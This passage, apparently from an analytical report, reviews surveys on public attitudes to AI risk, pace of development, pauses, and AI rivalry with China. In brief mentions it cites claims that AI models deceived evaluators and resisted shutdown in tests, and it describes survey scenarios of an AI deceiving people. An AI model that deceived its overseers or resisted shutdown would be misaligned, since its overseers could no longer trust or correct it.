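R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. With the unrounded figures this gives 0.964. Benefit had the larger weight, so of two equally risky uses of AI, people tended to prefer the one they found more useful, and differences in usefulness mattered somewhat more than differences in risk.

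This 96% describes variation between topics. For example, Germans' average ratings of how risky and how useful AI diagnosis is closely predict how much they like it on average. The figure does not mean that views of risk and benefit explain 96% of the disagreement between individual Germans, because averaging removes nearly all of that disagreement before the analysis begins. About 232 people rated each statement (1,100 × 15 / 71), so although individual ratings of overall value had a standard deviation of about 58 points, their average has a standard error of only about 4.

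Brauner and colleagues also compared participants by averaging each person's 15 answers. The correlations they report imply that risk and benefit explain about 80% of the variation between people in overall value. Because these are also averages, a person's opinion of one particular use would be harder to predict. Participants' age, gender and readiness for technology and AI explained no more than 10% of the variation in risk, benefit or overall value. A company could use the 96% result to guess which products people will dislike, but the result gives almost no information about who will dislike AI.

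It is also unclear what "explain" means when the predictors and the outcome are so similar. Participants rated each statement as useful or useless and as positive or negative, one after the other. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI in court may call it negative, useless and risky without having weighed the risks against the benefits.

For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from drafting emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each person saw 12 uses and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the five qualities would explain at least half of the variation in acceptability between uses. They tested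 this by repeatedly fitting a model to 99 of the uses and predicting the one left out. The model explained 91.4% of the variation.

With only risk and benefit, the share fell to 69.6%. People can therefore object to a use of AI that they consider safe and useful, because it seems deceptive or unnatural. Benefit counted most for personal uses. Reduced accountability made a significant difference only when organisations used AI, perhaps because people who consult a chatbot about their own lives answer only to themselves. The least acceptable use, letting AI decide about launching nuclear weapons, scored 1.31. Of the raters, 94% called it risky and only 8% saw a benefit, though it did not have the most extreme score on any single quality.

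To check whether people had ticked bad qualities for whatever they disliked, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each use's qualities separately among those who accepted it and those who rejected it, then gave the two groups equal weight. This kept a use from looking risky just because most of its raters disapproved of it. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation. The adjustment also removes real information, so the best estimate probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%.

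The check also showed that, in this sample, people who accepted a use and those who rejected it agreed much more about which uses were risky than about which were beneficial. Across the 100 uses, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.69 for risk but only 0.20 for benefit.

As in Germany, the 91.4% figure applies to average ratings. Differences between the uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. A model that explains 91.4% of the differences between uses therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in individual ratings (0.914 × 0.367 = 0.34).

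### Fear in 20 countries

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). People feared AI judges most or second most in all 20 countries, and AI journalists least or second least in 17.

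The researchers propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job requires. Participants rated how much each occupation needs eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and how much of each trait AI could ever have. If someone thinks a judge needs 90 points of fairness and AI could reach only 70, AI fails that requirement. For each person and occupation, the researchers counted how many of the eight requirements AI could meet according to that person's ratings. They predicted that a higher count would go with less fear.

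Fear was lower when more of the eight requirements were met, but for individuals the relation was tiny. Each additional requirement met went with about one point less fear out of 100, a difference of only about eight points between none and all eight. The number of requirements met explained 0.4% of the variation in individual fear, but 40% of the variation in the 120 averages for each occupation in each country. Much of that 40% came from differences between occupations that hold across countries, and the share fell to about 15% once the researchers allowed for them.

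The theory therefore helps somewhat to predict whether a country will be more afraid of AI doctors or AI managers, but it hardly helps to predict which of its citizens will be afraid. In China, Japan and Turkey the relation did not run in the expected direction, and in most countries people feared AI judges much more than the model predicted. A person may want a human judge even if a machine would be fairer, because a human can be held responsible for a verdict. The eight traits would not cover that reason, although it resembles the loss of accountability that mattered to Eriksson and colleagues' respondents.

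Some of the difference between countries may come from how people use a 100-point scale, since some cultures favour extreme answers more than others. The choice of question also matters, because people can be excited about AI in general and still not want it as a judge. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier survey of eight countries in which Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians were more excited about AI than people in richer countries, yet Indians were among the most fearful in the 20-country study.

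General views of science may explain more. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries judged whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of their answers overall, and one of the strongest in every country. The researchers also sorted people into 11 groups by their values, without using their answers about AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, so most of the disagreement about AI was between people with broadly similar values.

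### Worry for society and for oneself

In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. About 43% worried more about society than about themselves, and 2.4% worried more about themselves.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a survey of 1,505 American adults. 55% were not confident that people in general would keep the ability to think critically, and 15% were confident. But among chatbot users, 42% said that AI had improved their own critical thinking and only 8% said that it had made it worse. While 69% of adults expected AI to weaken human bonds, only 13% of chatbot users often felt anxious when they thought about AI.

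One explanation is that people consider themselves less gullible or less lazy than others. They can't all be right, and 39% of the users admitted to becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. But it can also be reasonable to worry more about society than about oneself. If a forecast gives everyone a 10% chance of losing their job, the risk to each person is moderate, but 10% of a country losing their jobs would be a disaster.

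People who worry about a risk can be less exposed to it than people who do not. In Anthropic's survey, about a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it. Many of those who worried may have been thinking of their children or others.

### Possible, worrying and expected

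Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano conclude in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that most people reject the most extreme negative views of AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) They surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, and most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). This seems to conflict with the polls in which majorities worry, such as a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

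The German ratings help to explain how both results can be true, because Brauner and colleagues measured expectation separately from risk. Across their 71 statements the correlation between the two was only 0.15, which was not significant. These are some of their average scores, where a negative expectation means that people leaned towards thinking it would not happen within ten years:

| In ten years, AI … | Expectation | Perceived personal risk |
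|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | +15 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | +65 |

On average, the German respondents leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI, but not towards expecting AI to destroy humanity. They still rated the destruction of humanity as risky, but they rated AI in the courts as riskier and even less likely. These risk ratings are evidently not estimates of probability multiplied by harm, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as quick impressions. Respondents expected many lost jobs more than they expected a threat to their own professional future, which again shows people expecting harm mainly to others, though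 22.5% of the sample had already retired.

An American might think there is a 5% chance that AI will take over the world and a 60% chance that it will destroy many jobs. If asked whether AI could threaten human survival, this person may well say they are somewhat concerned, because 5% is a lot for such an outcome. They may disagree with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world" because they do not expect it to happen. They will probably put job loss first on a list of harms. A headline writer could report these answers as fear, calm or economic worry, even though all three reflect the same opinion.

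In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Those in the middle may be both very concerned and very excited, or may have no strong feelings.

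Opinion may also have changed since 2023. Guingrich and Graziano collected their data seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and about half of their participants had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. By September 2026, YouGov was reporting a rapid rise in concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Asking a new sample about the 2023 statements would show how much of the difference between the two results comes from the wording and how much from three years of news about AI.

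## How fast the public wants AI to go

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, 64% of adults called its development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

Two polls from earlier in 2026 asked nearly the same question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the results of one from February. The other, a Fox News poll of registered voters, asked about the "use" of AI.

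| Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's development (AP-NORC, September) | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| AI's advance (Pew, February) | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Use of AI (Fox, early 2026) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |

The share answering "too quickly" (first column) hardly varies between polls, but the other shares do. "About right" and "too slow" together totaled 35% in the AP-NORC poll, about 36% in the Fox poll and only 21% in the Pew poll, where 16% said they were not sure. People without an opinion probably choose "about right" when a pollster gives them no easy way to say they are unsure. A journalist who counted only respondents who gave an opinion would report that 75% said "too quickly" in the Pew poll (63 / 84), compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll (64 / 99).

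AI use can grow without the technology advancing, as when a school gives every pupil a chatbot. The similar results for questions about development and use suggest that many respondents answer both from the same general feeling that there is too much AI too soon. A Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026 came closer to measuring surprise. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which people who welcome the pace could also say.

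Small differences between such polls mean little. YouGov (2026) reports that in early May, 71% of Americans said AI was progressing too fast. Three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer to a similar question, so the overall figure must have been several points lower. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks.

### Slowing down or stopping

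In September 2026 CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The Quinnipiac University Poll of the same month gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that month that AI was developing too fast.

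The answer options may explain the odd result that more people seem to want a slowdown than object to the speed. People without a firm view often choose an answer that looks moderate. On AP-NORC's list that answer was "about right", but slowing down also looks moderate when the list includes stopping. Quinnipiac's option for stopping also gave safety as a reason, which AP-NORC's question didn't mention.

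In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. Since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 9% of Americans (86 − 77) supported the standards without choosing either of those answers. These people may tolerate slower development without wanting it.

### The wish to lead the world

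Americans seem to answer differently when asked about national leadership in AI. In spring 2025, RAND asked them how important it was for their country to lead the world in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). In response, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more.

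RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition". That describes the 37% well, but it is too strong for somebody who chose 6, one step above the midpoint. Another 13% chose the midpoint and 15% chose a lower number. The average was about 7.3.

Men rated American leadership as more important than women did, and ratings tended to rise with age. People with no education beyond high school gave lower ratings than others. People more familiar with AI gave higher ratings, but familiarity had hardly any relation to concern about a Chinese lead. RAND takes this as a sign that the concern comes from people's general views of China and not from fears about AI in particular. That is plausible, but two opposite effects could also have cancelled out, since familiarity might make some people more impressed by what China could do with AI and others less afraid of the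 technology whoever has it.

In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

A question about American leadership alone doesn't make respondents weigh it against other goals. They can call it very important and then say the same about safety, jobs and the environment. AP-NORC, however, asked about several goals for the government's approach to AI. Eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control, and about as many called protecting workers extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

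That last figure is close to Pew's 43%, so people seem to have rated the goal about the same in a list as on its own. To a reader, 43% alone looks like solid support for a race, but next to the 80% for human control, the race looks like a secondary concern.

Even on AP-NORC's list, people did not have to choose between goals, because they rated each one separately and could call all of them extremely important. A voter might rate American leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9. RAND would count this voter among the 72%. On a list of goals, safety would come out slightly ahead. In a poll that required a choice between the two, the voter would pick safety, and a headline could then describe the voter as willing to let China win. None of these results would be false, but only the list would show that the voter values the two goals almost equally.

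### Safety rules or staying ahead of China

Several pollsters have asked voters to choose between strict AI rules and a lead over China. Swartz reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them. A majority had also chosen stricter rules in March 2025, when the firm's question described a milder consequence, that American companies would become less competitive globally.

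Swartz concludes that voters value both safety and the American lead, and put safety first when they have to choose. That is the natural reading of the answers, but at least two others are possible. The question includes the word "potentially", so some voters may choose the rules because they doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. Others may care little about the threat to that lead because they think the United States doesn't have one. In Pew's June survey, 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure.

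The Change Research question also mentions a downside to strict rules but none to going without them. Supporters of regulation would say this leaves out their side of the dispute. AIPI (2026), a report on a voter survey by the AI Policy Institute, summarises their argument that AI models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that such failures would become intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure or defence. A question that mentioned these dangers as well as China might have produced a larger majority for rules.

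Slowing China's AI development is another option, which the choice between rules and America's lead leaves out. In the March 2025 survey, most voters supported both slowing China's development and keeping America's lead. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from October 2023, found that 71% of Americans disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, and 18% approved. The theory of zero-sum belief predicts that people with such beliefs will want faster development at home and slower development abroad. These majorities fit the prediction about development abroad much better than the one about development at home, but polls of the whole public can't show whether the people with zero-sum beliefs are the ones who want to slow China.

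Some pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed instead of between rules and leadership. In a survey reported in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's potential risks, and two in ten preferred "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China". An earlier Axios Harris poll, in May 2025, offered a similar choice about businesses, without mentioning China, and 23% favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). If rivalry with China were a powerful argument for speed, the Fox poll should have found clearly more support for speed, but it didn't. However, Fox interviewed voters and Harris interviewed all adults, seven months apart, so this comparison could miss a modest effect.

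In both polls, the cautious option is hard to refuse. The other 77% in the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", and few people would oppose getting it right. AURN's *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports this result, but the question does not support the headline, because someone can want companies to take their time and believe that they already do.

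Politico's respondents, by contrast, were divided over whether to slow down and risk falling behind. The wording included this possible drawback of slowing down, but not the idea that slower work might be better. Support for caution ranges from about half of the public to about 80%, and much of that difference probably comes from how attractive pollsters make caution sound.

### Pauses and bans

Answers vary even more widely in polls about stopping AI development. The highest figures tend to come from yes-or-no questions, some of them asked by organisations that want development stopped. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In autumn 2025 it surveyed 2,000 American adults, after explaining terms such as "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" to them.

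The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof first, a total of 57%. Only 5% wanted either kind developed "as quickly as possible".

The 64% includes people with very different expectations. Someone who expects scientists to prove superhuman AI safe within two years is asking for a short delay, while someone who thinks such a proof is impossible is in effect asking for a ban. The institute also describes the 5% as supporters of the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but a person can be content with the present pace and still not want AI developed as quickly as possible. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% considered the pace about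 right.

In the same survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both (64 + 73 − 100). They may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, or may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious.

In the institute's poll, 64% supported a pause, more than twice the 30% who told Quinnipiac a year later that companies should stop until the safety of their systems can be evaluated. The policies are similar, but Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, so its 30% includes only people who like stopping best. A question about a pause alone also gets a yes from people who would rather slow down but prefer a pause to carrying on as before. If all of Quinnipiac's 30% would accept a pause when offered nothing else, and so would 72% of the 47% who preferred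 to slow down, the total would be 30 + 0.72 × 47, or 64%. The two polls could therefore reflect the same public opinion, with a pause as the first choice of a minority and an acceptable second choice for many others.

In late September 2026, the public affairs and communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, without including any condition about safety. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything". According to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it if somebody did.

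The question was about companies, so some of the 58% may object mainly to the power that such a system would give its owners, rather than to the risk of losing control of it. They might think differently about one built by an international scientific body. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations first when asked who should decide the course of advanced AI.

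Support can also be high for an actual bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A voter who likes only one of these measures has to decide whether it is worth accepting the other, so the 68% does not measure support for either one alone.

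### The pause polls of 2023

Pollsters had come across the effect of wording soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) compares two American polls about it. YouGov asked about a pause on certain kinds of AI development and, depending on how it framed the question, found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. The research organisation Rethink Priorities then repeated the question, but said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of more than 1,000. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one.

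Support was seven to ten points lower with the vaguer wording. The larger number nudged respondents, but it also gave relevant evidence to anyone who knew little about AI and wanted to know how widely experts shared the worry. It misled respondents a little if they took 1,000 signatories for the majority view, since the number doesn't show how many technology leaders declined to sign.

Some of the drop may have other causes, since Rethink Priorities surveyed a different sample later, when the letter was no longer fresh news.

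Fear of extinction doesn't fully explain support for a pause, even if only 51% of the public supported one. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. If both estimates are right, at least 5% of the public wanted a pause without being concerned about extinction, or at least 12% if YouGov's lowest figure for the pause is more accurate. These people may have been thinking about jobs or misinformation, or seen little harm in waiting six months.

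### Views in China

Support for a pause was lower in the few Chinese surveys that included the question. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two leading universities, and reported the results in China Brief. Of these students, 35% favoured pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43% opposed it. Most (80%) agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

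These surveys probably exaggerate the contrast with American support of 51% to 61%. The students' question, as China Brief prints it, does not mention technology leaders who wanted a pause, and the drop from YouGov's result to that of Rethink Priorities suggests that such endorsements affect support. The American polls were also a year older and covered the general public, not students at elite universities who may expect to build careers on AI.

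In a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, support for a pause depended heavily on its scope. Of the Chinese respondents, 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Fewer than 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, about 33% supported some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. Yet 91% of the centre's respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

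Regulation was also more popular than a pause among the students, 85% of whom wanted the government to regulate AI. In the United States, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of adults would favour federal regulation. Support for regulation exceeded support for a pause by 50 percentage points in China and 19 in the United States, but the 85% may be inflated. Although the survey was anonymous, students had to submit their WeChat accounts to get paid, and China Brief warns that some may have given answers they thought acceptable to the authorities, who favour regulating AI. The researchers considered most of their other questions apolitical, so students had less reason to hide their views on a pause.

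Most of the students (61%) also thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Cooperation matters to how fast people want AI to go because a joint slowdown would remove the main argument against slowing down, that the other side will pull ahead. American voters were almost evenly divided in a May 2026 poll, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). The students were asked for a prediction and the voters for a policy preference, so a student could expect AI to be unsafe without cooperation and still not trust the United States enough to want to cooperate.

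## Which people fear AI or want it slowed

People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely than others to want its development slowed. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how close this connection is, and what kind of people see AI as dangerous, using surveys that measure personality, ideology and values alongside views of AI. In nearly all of these surveys, people were questioned only once, so the results can show which attitudes go together but not which came first.

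### Slowing AI and banning it

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, who rated statements about AI from 1 to 7. Three statements were about slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation. Three others were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines. The average ratings were 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4. Respondents were therefore about as willing to ban the most advanced AI as to slow AI in general, and those who supported one tended to support the other (a correlation of 0.64).

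The researchers measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans. Adding trust raised this to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

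| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Being a woman | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Conservatism | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

These are standardised coefficients. The 0.49 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk but are alike on every other predictor, their support for slowing AI typically differs by 0.49 standard deviations, or about three quarters of a point on the seven-point scale.

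Conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans than liberals (0.10), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for perceived risk. Conservatism did not predict support for slowing AI at any step of the analysis. Conservatives in 2023 may have been more in favour of bans because they saw somewhat more danger in advanced AI.

The format of the questions may exaggerate the importance of perceived risk. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and they would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans, because agreeing with any item on either scale raised the score. The slowdown scale included one reversed statement ("I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development"), which partly cancels this tendency and could be why perceived risk seems to matter more for bans than for slowing. Respondents seemed slightly inclined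 to agree. A perfectly consistent respondent's ratings for supporting and opposing such regulation would add up to 8, but the average ratings added up to 8.3.

The result for trust in government is easy to misread. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, yet the simple correlation between this trust and support for slowing AI was about −0.05, which is practically nothing. It became positive only when they compared people with similar trust in AI companies and AI technologies. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is

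b = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Trust in AI companies correlated at −0.41 with support for slowing AI and at 0.50 with trust in government. This gives (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.21. People who trust the government often trust companies too, and the two kinds of trust pull in opposite directions. A pollster who simply compared people who trust the government with people who don't would find almost no difference in how much they want AI slowed.

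### Dominance and manipulation

If perceived risk is closely tied to how fast people want AI to develop, theories about dominance need to explain who perceives the risk. Few researchers have directly tested how social dominance orientation (SDO) relates to views of AI, and even fewer have tested competitive-world belief. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related traits.

A cross-sectional survey of 325 people measured the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and narcissism. Machiavellianism and psychopathy helped predict how risky people considered present-day AI, even after controlling for the overlap among the three traits and for the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Participants also judged the plausibility and probability of scenarios, based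 on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, in which an AI deceives people because it is intelligent enough to see the advantage. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad traits were also associated with these judgements.

This bears on the argument that people who fear AI are projecting human motives onto it. Manipulative people may find it easy to imagine a manipulative machine, but they might also be quicker to notice real opportunities for deception, in which case the trait would improve their judgement instead of distorting it. Machiavellianism differs from SDO because it concerns how someone treats other individuals, while SDO concerns which groups should be on top. A person can want their nation to dominate without manipulating their colleagues.

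The most direct evidence on SDO comes from a survey of 472 Serbians by Jovančević and colleagues. The detailed results are less clear-cut than the contrast they report between men and women. The table shows standardised coefficients for SDO and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA); "n.s." means not significant.

| Attitude | SDO, men | SDO, women | RWA, men | RWA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general is positive | 0.17 (n.s.) | 0.16 | −0.21 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
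| ChatGPT may impair thinking | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| ChatGPT is a danger to humanity | – | – | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.13 |

Men and women high in SDO were about equally positive about AI in general. The coefficient for men was not significant, mainly because the sample included only about 130 men. The sexes differed in whether SDO was associated with fearing that ChatGPT impairs thinking. Jovančević and colleagues didn't test this difference, but judging from their p-values, it is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, they removed non-significant links from the model after seeing the data, which tends to make the remaining links look more certain than they are.

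The final model retained no direct link between SDO and seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. This is the attitude closest to fear of an AI takeover, which both dual-process predictions about SDO concern. The lack of a link and the more positive view of AI in general among people high in SDO both fit the idea that they see AI as a tool. The lack of a link would also fit if some of them see AI as a tool and others see it as a rival.

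An unreliable scale could also hide a real association. The researchers measured SDO with three items whose Cronbach's alpha was only 0.36, while the scale for fear of impaired thinking had an alpha of 0.84. At these reliabilities, the observed correlation between the two would be about 55% of the true one (√(0.36 × 0.84) = 0.55), so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22.

The results also did not replicate in two other surveys. In one, of 117 Serbians, neither social dominance orientation (SDO) nor right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) was a significant predictor. In the other, of 112 Germans, people high in SDO were less inclined to see ChatGPT as a useful personal assistant (−0.23). Both samples were too small to be conclusive, and none of the three surveys asked how fast AI should develop.

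Views of military AI are a better guide to how people think about control through AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and in how much humans decided. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was believing that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish attitude to military force.

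The researchers had expected people who see AI as risky to oppose military AI, but these people supported it more than others did. The researchers suggest that some respondents think their own side needs military AI because the technology is dangerous. Another possibility is that people who think AI is powerful rate both its risks and its military value highly. Fear of AI may therefore not always lead people to want restraint. It usually did among Bullock and colleagues' respondents, but those questions were about slowing AI for everyone, whereas a military system gives one side an advantage over another.

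### AI that serves authority

Right-wing authoritarianism is more clearly related to views of AI than social dominance orientation (SDO) is, though the relation depends on what the AI is for. In *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,027 Germans online and found that authoritarianism was strongly linked to approval of AI surveillance, weakly linked to approval of self-driving cars, and not significantly linked to views of robots. Authoritarians also had both positive and negative attitudes toward technology as a whole.

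Authoritarianism can be strongly associated with support for AI surveillance even if authoritarians like self-driving cars better. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, people low in authoritarianism rate surveillance 2.0 and cars 3.4, while people high in it rate them 3.0 and 3.5. The two groups then differ by 1.0 point on surveillance and only 0.1 on cars, though both prefer the cars.

An American survey from 2021 shows a similar pattern for conservatism, which is related to authoritarianism but not the same. In that survey, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predicting crime and in autonomous weapons. Commitment to democracy may matter too. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support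 for artificial intelligence*, which also used German survey data, found that people more committed to liberal democracy were less willing to have AI used in politics, but only at high levels of decision-making.

Authoritarians who favour AI that strengthens the authorities may simply favour surveillance and policing, with or without AI. To test this, researchers would have to ask some people about cameras watched by police officers and others about cameras watched by AI. If authoritarianism predicts support equally well in both cases, the use of AI does not explain that support.

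ChatGPT has no obvious connection with authority, and authoritarians view it less favourably. In the larger Serbian survey, men high in RWA were more likely to think that ChatGPT impairs thinking, and women high in RWA were slightly more likely to see it as a danger to humanity. In the German sample, people high in RWA had more negative attitudes to AI and were more likely to fear impaired thinking, but they were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a good learning tool. These views are compatible, since a strict parent might approve of a chatbot that drills children in grammar and still worry that they will stop thinking for themselves.

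None of this shows how fast authoritarians want AI to develop. Someone who wants the police to have facial recognition now may still want to ban superintelligence, which would threaten the authority of the police as much as anyone else's.

### Cultural values

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues designed their study partly to test ideas from the cultural theory of risk. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology with four items each. They also asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

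The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates many relations at once along paths chosen in advance. In this model, values affect perceived benefit, and both affect support for using and governing AI. The four values mattered most in explaining support for governance. Including them raised the share of variation explained from 9% to 24% for support for careful management, and from 8% to 20% for support for government regulation.

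Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but hardly affected views on how to govern it. Without the paths from perceived benefit, the model still explained 22% of the variation in support for careful management and 19% in support for regulation. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation. People with high incomes or analytical jobs tended to support both. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of dislike of AI, since it also reflects what people think of governments.

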